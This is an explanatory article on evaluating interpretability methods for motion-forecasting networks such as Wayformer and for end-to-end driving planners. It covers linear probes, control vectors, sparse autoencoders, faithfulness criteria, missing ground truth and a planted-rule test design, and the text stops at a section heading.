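# How to Evaluate Interpretability Methods for Trajectory Prediction Models

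## Trajectory prediction models and the concepts extracted from them

Trajectory prediction, also known as motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where cars, pedestrians and cyclists will move over the next few seconds. In an automated vehicle with a modular design, a perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, the predictor forecasts their paths, and a planner then picks a path for the vehicle that keeps clear of them. A bad forecast can cause a collision even when perception and planning work as designed.

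Current predictors are neural networks. Nobody writes down the rules such a network uses to predict that a car will turn left, and reading its weights does not reveal them. Interpretability methods are used to find concepts inside the network, which are patterns in its internal numbers that a person can interpret, such as "left turn" or "car ahead". Several methods can extract such concepts, but it is harder to tell good concepts from bad ones because nobody has a list of the correct concepts to compare them with.

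### One intersection, several futures

Suppose a car approaches a four-way intersection at 30 km/h, in a lane where it may go straight or turn left. Its light is green. Another car is 15 metres ahead, and two pedestrians have just stepped onto the crosswalk of the road to the left. Where will the first car be in five seconds?

Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022), in *Wayformer*, describe a network for this kind of problem. *Beyond Self-Play* (2026), a work on traffic simulation, still uses Wayformer as its prediction component, and at least two groups of interpretability researchers have taken it apart. Its inputs are of four kinds:

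- the recent motion of the car in question, with position, velocity and acceleration at each past time step;
- the same quantities for the road users closest to it;
- the road, as a collection of short line segments that carry a type;
- the state of the nearby traffic lights.

The coordinates are centred on the car and rotated to match its heading, so left turns have similar coordinates whichever road they start from. The inputs include no camera images. Nayakanti and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the model never receives visual cues from pedestrians or the wheel angles of other cars. This also limits the explanations, because a concept named "pedestrian looks at the car" cannot be literally correct for a network that receives no such input.

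An encoder merges the four inputs into one set of vectors, the scene embedding. A decoder has a fixed number of learned query vectors, one for each possible future. It uses attention to update each query with a weighted average of the vectors in the scene embedding, then converts the query into one predicted path and its probability.

Trajectory prediction models output several futures because people in traffic choose among paths depending on an internal state that no one observes (*Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation*, 2024). In the invented scene above, a sensible output might have four modes: the car turns left after waiting for the pedestrians (probability 0.55), drives straight on (0.30), turns left without waiting (0.10), or stops behind the car ahead (0.05). The top-1 trajectory is the left turn after waiting.

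Wayformer also attaches a spread to every predicted position. For each mode $m$ and each future time step $t$ it outputs a mean and a standard deviation in both ground directions, which together form a mixture of Gaussians:

$$p(x_{1:T}, y_{1:T} \mid c) \approx \sum_{m=1}^{K} \pi_m(c) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\big(x_t \mid \mu^x_{m,t}, (\sigma^x_{m,t})^2\big)\, \mathcal{N}\big(y_t \mid \mu^y_{m,t}, (\sigma^y_{m,t})^2\big)$$

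Here $c$ is the scene inputs, $K$ is the number of modes and $\pi_m$ is the probability of mode $m$; the probabilities sum to one. The means give the predicted path for each mode, and the standard deviations usually grow with time, since a car's position in five seconds is less certain than its position in one. Taking the product over $t$ treats deviations at different time steps as independent within a mode, which is a simplification. Wayformer also predicts each road user separately, so the most likely paths of two cars can put them in the same place at the same time.

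Training selects the mode whose mean path lies closest to the car's recorded path. The loss then raises that mode's probability and moves its Gaussians towards the recorded path. It does not move the other modes towards that path, so they can cover other futures. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic scenes, the model predicts eight seconds of future from one second of history. For their benchmark results, Nayakanti and colleagues had the network output 64 modes and then merged these into six.

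### What prediction error measures

The usual yardstick for such a model is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. For a reference path $r$ and predicted mean paths $\mu_m$ it is

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{m} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mu_{m,t} - r_t \rVert_2$$

The minADE is the distance between the predicted and reference positions, averaged over all time steps, for the mode with the smallest average. Suppose the car in the example actually drives straight on, through the points (5, 0), (10, 0) and (15, 0), in metres. The left-turn mode, through (5, 0), (9, 3) and (10, 8), is off by 4.2 m on average. The straight mode, through (5, 0), (10, 1) and (15, 2), is off by 1.0 m. The minADE is therefore 1.0 m, although the model gave the left turn the higher probability. The probabilities affect the metric only through the choice of the few modes that are compared.

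minADE can also be computed against a path other than the recorded one. *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) computes the minADE of a modified Wayformer against the top-1 trajectory of the unmodified model. minADE then measures how much the model's behaviour changed, so a large value no longer means a bad prediction.

Neither version measures whether an explanation is correct. If one engineer explains the predicted wait by the pedestrians on the crosswalk and another by the car ahead, at most one of them is right, but the minADE is the same because the model and its predictions are the same. An accurate model also doesn't have to rely on the inputs that a human driver would use. Makansi and colleagues, whose work Motzkus and colleagues summarise, attributed predictions to the different inputs and found that the road layout and the other road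 users had only marginal influence. The same concern applies to planners. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a vehicle's own past motion is enough for high scores on common benchmarks. A model that relies on past motion may predict the wait in the example well without using the pedestrians at all.

### From activations to concepts

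While the network processes a scene, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Most concept methods are based on the hypothesis that a property such as speed corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that activations further along the direction correspond to faster road users. The methods differ in how they find the direction.

Linear probes need labels, which motion data lack, so Taş and Wagner (2024) used thresholds to derive them in *Words in Motion*. They labelled a road user's direction "straight" if its changes in heading add up to less than 15° and "left" or "right" if they add up to more, with a separate class for stationary objects. Speeds under 25 km/h count as low, those from 25 to 50 km/h as moderate and those above 50 km/h as high. For acceleration, they divided the distance travelled by the distance the road user would have covered at its initial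 speed. A ratio below 0.9 means "decelerating" and one above 1.1 means "accelerating". These cut-offs are choices, and they give different labels to cars travelling at 24 km/h and 26 km/h, even though the cars' motion may be nearly the same.

The probe is a single linear layer. It computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ from activations $h$, which gives one probability per class, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ to fit these probabilities to the labels. Taş and Wagner trained their probes alongside three predictors (Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR) but blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the predictors, so the probes did not affect the activations. For properties with continuous values, the probe is a linear regression instead of a classifier. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) use one for velocity and acceleration in *Driving the Wrong Way*.

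A control vector starts from the same labels but is meant for intervention. Taş and Wagner build one for speed as follows:

1. Collect scenes with the label "low speed" and scenes with the label "high speed".
2. Run the predictor on both sets and store the activations for the most recent time step of the observed motion.
3. Subtract the low-speed activations from the high-speed ones, number by number.
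4. Apply principal component analysis to the differences and keep one component, which yields a single direction $v$.
5. At prediction time, replace the activations $h$ by $h + \tau v$ and let the rest of the network run as usual.

The factor $\tau$ sets the strength. A positive value should speed up the predicted car, and a negative value should slow it down. Taş and Wagner also built vectors for acceleration, direction (from left to right) and type of road user (from pedestrian to vehicle).

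Both methods can only find what someone thought of labelling. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. Its motivation is an observation about neural networks in general: a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. An SAE rewrites the activations in terms of a larger dictionary of directions, only a few of which may be in use at a time. For activations $h$, the version that Motzkus and colleagues apply to Wayformer computes

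$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each dictionary entry, or unit, a value. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ multiplies the direction of each nonzero unit by the unit's value and sums the results to form the reconstruction $\hat{h}$.

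For example, suppose $h$ is (3.2, 4.0) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that measures how far $h$ extends along each direction returns 3.2, 4.0 and 5.12. With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only the largest value, 5.12. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5.12 to get about (3.07, 4.10), so a single unit approximates both numbers in $h$, at a distance of 0.16 from $h$.

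Training looks for the weights that keep this error low across many scenes. The loss in Motzkus and colleagues' work is

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises the reconstruction error and the second penalises large unit values, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. Taş and Wagner have no TopK step and rely on the second term alone for sparsity. They also give their SAE a different role: they compute the differences between opposing scenes in terms of SAE units, reduce them to one vector and decode the result, which gives a refined control vector. Nothing in any of these losses refers to traffic. A unit earns its place in the dictionary by helping to rebuild the activations, whether or not it means anything to a person.

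SAE dictionary sizes vary widely. Motzkus and colleagues trained an SAE with 49,152 units, four times the dimension of Wayformer's scene embedding, and allowed 128 of them to be active per scene. Motzkus and Bernhard, who study planners, tried dictionaries of 64 to 1,024 units and settled on 256 with 64 active. Large dictionaries tend to contain dead units, which never activate on any scene. Motzkus and Bernhard, like Gagvani and colleagues, add a term to the loss that brings these units back into use.

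An experimenter can change the value of an SAE unit, decode the result, and pass the altered activations to the rest of the network. Steering raises or lowers the value, while ablation sets it to zero or to its average.

### How a unit gets its name

An SAE delivers numbered units without meanings. To name unit $i$, a researcher runs a reference set $X$ of scenes through the model and picks the $n$ scenes in which the unit is most active:

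$$S_i = \underset{S \subseteq X,\; |S| = n}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{s \in S} z_i(s)$$

A person then looks at each unit's top scenes and labels the concept they seem to share. Every top scene that Motzkus and colleagues show for unit 6958 of their Wayformer SAE contains a left turn, so they labelled the unit "left turn". They proposed a slight right bend along the lane for unit 7828, and dense traffic with pedestrians on the pavement for unit 21952. Unit 23899 responded to a single recorded scenario, which suggests memorisation. A second AI model can suggest labels for ordinary photographs, but for bird's-eye views of traffic they had to rely on manual inspection, and they describe some of their interpretations as ambiguous.

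Naming thousands of units this way is slow, so researchers often name groups of units instead. Gagvani and colleagues grouped units that tend to be active together and took the 50 scenes in which each group was most active. They named each group by the most common route instruction in those scenes and whether the scenes' average speed was above or below the norm. Motzkus and Bernhard also rank scenes by how much a unit contributes to the output instead of how active it is, because a unit can be highly active in a scene but contribute little to the decision.

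A name based on a unit's most extreme cases is a hypothesis about the whole unit. For example, cars turning left also tend to be slow, inside an intersection and near oncoming traffic, so ten left turns fit a unit for "slow car inside an intersection" as well as they fit one for "left turn". The alternative is to choose a property first and then search for it, as *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does for robots. The experimenter then has a known value to check against, but loses the chance of finding something unexpected.

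### Planners that score candidate trajectories

Some of the most detailed work on concepts in driving is on end-to-end planners. These map camera images and the vehicle's state to a path for that vehicle, without separate perception and prediction modules. Some planners output one path directly, while others score many candidate trajectories and follow the best one.

The planner of Gagvani and colleagues takes a front-camera image, four seconds of the vehicle's own past motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight), and generates 50 candidate trajectories, each five seconds long. A scoring head, a small network at the end, estimates each candidate's average distance from the path the human driver took, and the planner selects the candidate with the lowest estimate. Motzkus and Bernhard examine two planners that instead estimate a driving-quality score. GTRS has a separate head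 for each component of the score, including collisions, traffic-light compliance, staying on the drivable area and progress, while iPad predicts the overall score. The benchmark for the result is EPDMS, an extended version of that score.

Predictors and scoring planners can share much of their architecture, but a concept does not mean the same thing in both. Wayformer's probabilities describe what another road user may do, while a planner's scores rate what its own vehicle should do, and several candidates can score well at once. A predictor has to derive a "left turn" concept from motion, lanes and neighbours because its input doesn't include the other car's route, but in a planner that receives the instruction "left", the same concept may be little more than a copy of that input.

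The SAE's position also affects what its units represent and what an edit can change. Motzkus and colleagues placed the SAE on Wayformer's scene embedding, which all modes share, so an edit can alter the shape and probability of every mode. Motzkus and Bernhard placed theirs directly before the scoring step, where the planner holds one vector per candidate. A "car ahead" unit can therefore have different values for a candidate that brakes and one that hits the leading car. An edit there can change which candidate the planner selects, but not the candidates themselves.

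### What it means for a concept to be faithful or useful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model computes, plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, and useful to the degree that it helps someone do a task better. People easily mistake plausibility for faithfulness. For example, ten pictures of left turns under the heading "left turn" are persuasive even if no one has tested what the unit they are meant to explain does.

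Researchers who call a concept "faithful" may be making any of four claims, and "useful" covers two more. The table lists each claim for a unit named "car ahead".

| Claim | What would count as a test |
|---|---|
| Faithful: the concept can be read from the activations | Tell from the activations alone, in new scenes, whether there is a car ahead |
| Faithful: the concepts together reproduce the predictions | Replace the activations by the SAE's reconstruction and compare the predicted paths |
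| Faithful: the concept responds to the cue it is named after | Remove the leading car from the scene, keep everything else, and see whether the unit falls silent |
| Faithful: changing the concept changes the prediction as its name implies | Raise the unit's value and see whether the predicted car slows down or keeps its distance |
| Useful: the concept helps people understand the model | Ask people to anticipate the model's output with and without the concept |
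| Useful: the concept helps engineers correct the model | Edit the concept and compare the driving with what other methods achieve |

In practice, one of these claims can hold without the others. A probe may read "car ahead" from the activations simply because the inputs include the neighbours' positions, whether or not the decoder uses them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) makes the general point that a probe can reconstruct information the model never learned as a separate variable. Reproducing the predictions is a property of the whole dictionary, so an SAE with perfect reconstruction would pass even if every feature name were wrong.

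A unit may seem to respond to one cue when it actually responds to another that often appears with it. For example, a vehicle close ahead often means that there is an intersection or a traffic light nearby, so a unit whose top scenes show a car ahead may actually respond to the traffic light. The only way to separate the two is to change one while holding the other fixed. This test is harder to set up for some names. "Left turn" describes what the car does, so researchers must first decide which cue to test, such as a turning lane or the beginning of a rotation in the past motion.

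Steering is the most direct of the four tests and also the easiest to overrate. If a large increase in a unit's value bends every predicted path to the left, then the unit can cause left turns, but this doesn't show whether it does so at ordinary values in ordinary scenes. Conversely, a unit may respond to its cue every time, yet ablating it may have no visible effect because other units carry the same information.

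A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. A dictionary of 49,152 accurate concepts may not help an engineer who has an afternoon to find out why the car braked. A concept also doesn't need a correct name to be useful for correcting a model. If ablating a unit makes a planner drive better, the improvement is real even if everyone has misunderstood the unit. The name matters far more for human understanding, because people reason with it. Someone who believes that a unit represents "car ahead" when it actually tracks the traffic light will predict the model's behaviour correctly at most intersections, but wrongly on an open road behind a slow lorry.

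## What ground truth is missing, and what stands in for it

A wrong name like that one can go unnoticed for a long time because there is nothing to check it against. Researchers can compare a predicted path with the path the car later took, but they have no record of why the network predicted it. In their Wayformer study, Motzkus and colleagues write that thorough benchmarking is not yet possible because ground-truth explanations and fine-grained concept annotations are missing.

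### Three kinds of missing ground truth

Three kinds of ground truth are missing. Motion datasets store positions, speeds and lane lines, but no labels for what is in a scene, such as "pedestrian on the crosswalk" or "car about to merge". Researchers also don't know which facts about the scene the model uses, where it stores them or how it combines them. Finally, people have not agreed on what many driving concepts mean. One engineer may say that a car is "yielding" as soon as it slows down, another only once it has let someone else go first.

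Even complete scene labels would not alone reveal what a model computes. Suppose two predictors receive the same scene, labelled "pedestrian on the crosswalk" and "car decelerating", and both forecast that the car will wait at the crosswalk. Predictor A relies on the pedestrian, while predictor B relies on the car's deceleration. The correct explanations therefore differ, but more labelling can't show which cue each predictor uses because that difference is inside the networks.

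Knowing what a model computes would not settle what its units mean either. If someone proved that a unit is active only when a pedestrian is within three metres of the car's lane, people could still disagree about whether the unit represents "yielding to a pedestrian".

### Labels computed from motion, and inputs already known

Image datasets often come with object classes, and text consists of words that already mean something to people. A trajectory is only a list of coordinates, which is why Taş and Wagner had to derive their labels from thresholds. The full set of classes is:

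| Property | Quantity | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sum of the changes in heading | Straight below 15° either way, otherwise left or right; stationary objects have their own class |
| Speed | Speed in km/h | Backwards below 0, low up to 25, moderate from 25 to 50, high above 50 |
| Acceleration | Distance travelled, divided by the distance at the initial speed | Decelerating below 0.9, constant from 0.9 to 1.1, accelerating above 1.1 |

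These labels are free and reproducible, but they don't always match the label a person would choose. A car that follows a 20° bend without leaving its lane gets "left" or "right". A car that swerves around an obstacle and back gets "straight" because its changes in heading cancel out. A car that brakes for a pedestrian gets "constant" if it then speeds up enough to make up the lost distance.

Taş and Wagner based the thresholds on the distribution of the data, which differs a lot between their two datasets. In the Waymo data, 62% of cases have low speed, so a probe that always predicts "low" is right 62% of the time. Backward motion makes up 4% of the Waymo cases and 24% of those in Argoverse 2, another public collection of recorded traffic. They take such differences as a sign that Argoverse contains more diverse traffic. Noise in the measured speed of parked cars might also explain some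 of the backward motion, since more than half of the Argoverse cases are stationary.

The speed classes also overlap with the type of road user. Pedestrians in the Waymo data average about 1.5 m/s (5 km/h), so practically all of them fall into the low class, while vehicles average about 12 m/s (43 km/h). A control vector that points from low to high speed may therefore also point from pedestrians to vehicles. Taş and Wagner's vectors for speed and for type of road user are only 11° apart, which they expected because vehicles are faster. So even correct speed labels don't guarantee a concept that is only about speed.

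The choice of threshold mattered more for the low class than for the high class when Taş and Wagner tested how closely the change in predicted speed follows a straight line as they increase the strength of the speed vector. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect line and negative if the line fits worse than a constant would. $R^2$ was 0.984 with the standard low and high classes and 0.987 when they replaced the high class with the moderate one, but it fell to −0.734 when they replaced the low class with the moderate one.

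Known inputs avoid the threshold problem. The planner of Gagvani and colleagues receives a route instruction, and Wayformer receives the lanes and the state of the traffic lights, so the experimenter knows these values exactly. With camera images, the experimenter can create a known difference by editing the picture. An interpretability method that recovers a known input from the activations has passed a basic check, but this doesn't show that the planner uses the input to choose a path.

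### Why a foundation model could not name the units

In Motzkus and colleagues' dictionary, 26,999 units activated at least once. At two minutes per unit, a person would need about 900 hours to inspect them all. A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, can suggest names for units when the top scenes are photographs, but Motzkus and colleagues had no such model for traffic scenes.

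A likely reason is that these models learn to connect pictures with words from captioned images, and few captions describe bird's-eye plots of lane lines and rectangles. A unit may also respond to something that is hard to see in a plot, such as a small change in speed during the last half second. A newer model might read the plots better, but its labels would still be guesses based on the unit's top scenes, and it could confuse cues that occur together just as easily as a person could.

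Motzkus and colleagues suggest grouping units whose activations correlate, which reduces the work but adds nothing to check the names against.

### Human labels of which road users matter

People can also say which road users matter in a scene. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) asked labellers to watch 20-second recordings from the Waymo dataset and mark every car, cyclist and pedestrian that influenced how the recording vehicle drove. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if at least one marked it. The instructions told labellers to include a road user when in doubt, but not to follow chains of causes, so in a queue only the car directly in front counted.

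On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were labelled causal. All five labellers agreed on most of these, but 24% were marked by only one. Roelofs and colleagues therefore call causality an "inherently subjective" label.

Predictors also respond to road users labelled non-causal, so a good interpretability method should not be expected to point to the same road users as these labels. In the same work, Roelofs and colleagues deleted all non-causal road users and ran several predictors on the result, including Wayformer. A human driver would not have driven differently, so the predictions should have stayed the same. Wayformer's average minADE rose only from 0.393 m to 0.406 m, but this was because increases and decreases partly cancelled out. The average absolute change per scene was 0.101 m, or about 26% of the original average minADE. Across all the models, this share was between 25%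 and 38%. Most scenes changed very little, but a small number changed by more than a metre.

The labels have some connection to what the models use. Averaged over the models, deleting causal road users changed minADE by 0.145 m, while deleting an equal number of non-causal ones changed it by 0.051 m. Distance may explain part of this difference, since causal road users were 28 m from the vehicle on average, compared with 49 m for all road users.

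Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a model may react to road users that no driver cares about because it infers where the road is from other vehicles instead of from the map. Their evidence is that some predictions broke the rules of the road layout after those road users were deleted. Another of their hypotheses is that the model handles nearly empty scenes badly because they are rare in the training data.

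Suppose a method explains a prediction by pointing to a row of parked cars. If the model uses them to locate the edge of the road, the explanation is faithful, but it would count as an error when scored against human labels. Engineers would especially want to know about this kind of dependence. The labels are better suited to finding where the model relies on different things than a driver would, which requires a faithful explanation.

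### Models with a planted mechanism

Researchers can obtain real ground truth about a network's computation by building the network around a mechanism they already know. Most work of this kind uses small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, describe how this works in InterpBench, a collection of such networks:

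1. A programmer writes a simple task in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer.
2. The compiler Tracr converts the program into the weights of a network.
3. These weights look unnatural, so InterpBench retrains the network. The training keeps its components aligned with the steps of the program and penalises contributions from all other components.

Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks to test whether AI agents can work out what each component does. For example, one network reads a sequence of symbols and computes the fraction so far that are "x". One of its components marks every "x", and another averages the marks. The agents received some inputs and outputs and a list of the relevant components, then formed hypotheses and tested them by intervening on the activations. An agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro described the overall task correctly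 for 83% of the networks, but its descriptions of individual components scored only 0.59 out of 1. These results are on different scales and can only be compared roughly, but the gap fits the idea that one can often guess what a network does from its inputs and outputs without knowing how it does it.

Planted mechanisms can also test the metrics. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that supposedly account for its behaviour. The usual faithfulness score measures how close the output stays to the intact network's when the signals on all other connections are replaced. Geng and colleagues swapped some connections in known circuits for the same number of wrong ones, then compared the scores with how often each circuit gave the same answers as the intact network on new inputs.

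The two measures often disagreed when the replacement signal was zero. On one InterpBench task, the circuit with the better score was the worse circuit in 71.7% of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered version. In those cases, it agreed with the intact network 61 percentage points less often on average. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the better-scoring circuit was the worse one in only 1.1% of comparisons on the same task. This comparison somewhat favours signals from other inputs, because Geng and colleagues also used them to measure the agreement. Even so, ablating concepts in a trajectory predictor by setting them to zero may give misleading results, because the rest of the network then receives inputs that may never have occurred in training.

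An easier way to get a known answer is to make an explanation method worse in controlled steps. *F-Fidelity* (2024) does this by adding random changes, so it is clear in advance how a good metric should rank the versions. This assumes that the original explanations were reasonably faithful. If they were wrong from the start, random changes may not make them any worse.

### Judging faithfulness without labels

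*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) proposes Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), a criterion that needs no labels. GEF assesses how well an explanation aligns with the model under perturbation, on the basis that when a perturbation changes what the model does, the explanation should change to a corresponding degree.

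Suppose three disturbances move a predicted path by 0.1 m, 0.8 m and 2.0 m. Explanation A changes by 1%, 7% and 22%, while explanation B changes by about 9% each time. Only A follows the model, and we can tell this without knowing the correct explanation.

Hedström and colleagues argue that earlier tests overlooked the geometry that the model has learned. Because a network is nonlinear, changes of the same size to its activations may alter the output greatly in one place and hardly at all in another. GEF accounts for this using differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. The methods they compared include SAEs. They tested GEF on language, images and tables, so motion data would be a new application.

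An explanation can meet this criterion by changing along with the model, yet fail to describe it. For example, an "explanation" that merely repeats the predicted path would follow the model perfectly and explain nothing. The criterion also can't detect a wrongly named SAE unit, because the name isn't used in the calculation.

The tester's choice of disturbances also matters. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* warns that common ones, such as setting pixels to zero, create inputs unlike the training data and can distort the model's behaviour. In traffic, deleting half a second of a car's history could have the same effect. For a predictor with several modes, the tester also has to define how much the output changed, for example whether a drop in a mode's probability from 0.55 to 0.30 is a larger change than a path that bends by one metre. Such decisions can affect the verdict. In experiments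 for *The Price of Freedom*, minor changes to an evaluation's settings altered its results significantly.

Different criteria can even rank the same explanations in opposite order. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show this for several common ones, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both apply to an explanation that selects a set $R$ of inputs as important. If $s(x)$ is the probability of the prediction for the full input $x$, then

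$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(\text{all except } R)$$

A faithful explanation should have a low sufficiency score, because keeping only the selected inputs should barely weaken the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing them should weaken it substantially.

Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.90 to a car waiting. The scene contains a pedestrian and a car ahead, and the predicted car has been slowing down. One explanation selects the pedestrian and the other selects the slowing down:

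| Explanation | Probability with only this input | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Slowing down | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The pedestrian is the better explanation by sufficiency but the worse one by comprehensiveness. Removing the pedestrian has little effect because the car ahead is also a reason to wait. Both scores are valid because the two criteria measure different things.

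*DeepFaith* (2025) combines many such metrics into a single objective and offers it as a surrogate for ground truth. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, so evaluators have to justify how they complete it for each use. They must say which altered inputs they compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Their analysis is limited to explanations that rate or select inputs, but the same choices come up for concepts. For example, an average over all scenes may be fine for comparing two SAEs, while a safety engineer may care more about the few scenes in which an explanation fails completely.

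### A synthetic predictor that yields to pedestrians

InterpBench tasks include counting and sorting. A similar test for trajectory prediction would need a traffic rule, and a small one is enough to show how it could work. Imagine generated scenes with a straight road, one crosswalk, a car and up to two pedestrians. The car is at distance $d$ from the crosswalk and drives at speed $v$. A pedestrian enters the car's lane at time $t_{\text{in}}$ and leaves it at $t_{\text{out}}$. The planted rule is

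$$q = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_{\text{in}} < d/v < t_{\text{out}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $q = 1$, the car brakes evenly and stops two metres before the crosswalk. Otherwise it keeps its speed.

A car driving at 8 m/s is 24 m from where a pedestrian will cross its lane, so it would arrive after 3 seconds. The pedestrian is 2.8 m from the lane and walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, entering after 2 seconds and leaving after 4.5. The car yields, and after 5 seconds it has travelled about 22 m instead of 40 m. If the pedestrian starts 7 m from the lane, they enter it after 5 seconds, and the car passes first.

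A network trained on these scenes might learn a shortcut such as "brake if any pedestrian is near" instead of the rule that generated the data. To plant the rule in the network, the experimenter reserves one direction in the activations for $q$ and trains the network with swaps, as in InterpBench. A swap replaces the value along this direction in a scene without pedestrians with the value from a yielding scene, and the network must then predict a stop. The training also penalises any influence on this decision that bypasses the reserved direction.

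A good test also includes a decoy that a method could mistake for the cause of yielding. The second pedestrian can play this role by standing on the pavement in nine out of ten yielding scenes without ever affecting the car. A method that finds the rule should return a concept that follows $q$ even when the decoy is absent or appears without a crossing pedestrian. The experimenter should also run the method on a second network trained on scenes in which cars never yield. If it returns an equally convincing "yielding" concept there, its explanation of the first network was only plausible.

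If a method fails this test, it can't find one clear rule in a small network, so there is little reason to trust what it finds in Wayformer. Success would show that the method can recover a rule of this kind when the network stores it in one direction and the scenes contain few distractions. A real predictor may still lack such a rule, use a gradual version of it, spread it over hundreds of units or apply it only to some modes.

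How the rule is planted can also favour some methods. SAEs and linear probes both look for directions, so a rule stored in one direction suits them. The experimenter should therefore also build other versions, such as one that spreads $q$ over several directions and one in which the car yields only if two separate signals are present.

Even a perfect match with $q$ would not determine which name to use. The programmer may call $q$ "yielding", but it is 1 whenever the car would otherwise reach the crosswalk while the pedestrian is in the car's lane, so "collision ahead" describes it just as well. An engineer who reads "collision ahead" may expect the car to brake for a stopped lorry too, which this network never learned to do.

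## Whether a concept can be read from the model's activations

Planted rules exist only in networks that someone has built for testing. For a predictor trained on real traffic, the easiest claim to test is that the activations contain the concept at all. The usual tool is a linear probe. An experimenter trains it on the activations from some scenes, lets it classify other scenes, and counts how often it is right:

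$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_s = y_s]$$

Here $y_s$ is the label of scene $s$ and $\hat{y}_s$ is the class to which the probe gives the highest probability. High accuracy means that weighted sums of the activations are enough to tell the classes apart.

### Speed probes on two datasets

On Argoverse 2, Taş and Wagner measured similar probe accuracies for RedMotion, Wayformer and HPTR, although Wayformer did slightly better on acceleration and worse on the type of road user. On Waymo, they probed RedMotion after each of its motion encoder's three modules and found little difference between them.

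Their most informative comparison is between two RedMotion models, one trained on Waymo and the other on Argoverse 2, both with 1.1 seconds of past motion and 8 seconds of future motion. The speed probe reached an accuracy of 0.945 on Waymo and 0.753 on Argoverse 2. The speed vector also steered the Waymo model more evenly than the Argoverse 2 model.

The baseline for these accuracies, always answering "low speed", is 62% on Waymo and 53% on Argoverse. If $a$ is the probe's accuracy and $b$ that of the most common class, the probe removes this share of the baseline's errors:

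$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

The result is 86% on Waymo and 47% on Argoverse, a wider gap than the one between the raw accuracies. These figures are approximate because the class shares are for the whole datasets and may differ slightly for the shortened Argoverse histories.

The labels may explain part of the gap. Argoverse has many parked cars, and measurement noise can determine whether a parked car is labeled "backwards" or "low". No probe can predict that noise reliably.

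The probes' success is not very surprising, since speed is one of the inputs. In Wayformer, Taş and Wagner probed the small network that processes the motion data before attention combines it with data about the road and the other road users. High accuracy there shows that the first few layers preserve the speed information they receive.

A probe is more informative when the network has to compute the property from its input. Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, probed a network that receives only dashcam video. Such a network must compare frames to compute looming, the growth of an approaching object in the image. Looming and other motion cues were easiest to read at the middle layers, while the probes separated collisions from harmless clips better towards the final layer.

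### How tightly the classes cluster

Accuracy doesn't show how far apart the classes are. For this, Taş and Wagner borrow a measure from research on neural collapse, a pattern in which training pulls the activations of each class towards their common mean. The class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) of classes $c$ and $c'$ is

$$\text{CDNV}_{c,c'} = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert_2^2}$$

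where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the activations in class $c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ is their average squared distance from it. If the low-speed and high-speed activations have variances of 2 and 6 and their means are 4 apart, the CDNV is 8 / 32 = 0.25. Complete collapse would give 0.

RedMotion had a CDNV of 0.95 on Waymo and 2.46 on Argoverse. Even 0.95 is far from collapse, since the squared spread within a class is about as large as the squared distance between the means. But a linear probe can still do well, because the activations have 128 dimensions and the probe uses only the direction that separates the classes. If the spread were equal in all dimensions, the standard deviation along that direction would be $\sqrt{0.95/128} \approx 0.09$ times the distance between the means, and the midpoint between the classes would be almost six standard deviations from either mean. An accurate probe therefore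 doesn't imply collapse.

Taş and Wagner suggest that Argoverse has the higher CDNV because its five seconds of past motion allow more varied movements than Waymo's 1.1 seconds. The longer history can't fully explain the weaker speed information, since the Argoverse speed probe reached only 0.753 even with the shorter history.

### Ego correlation and ego probing

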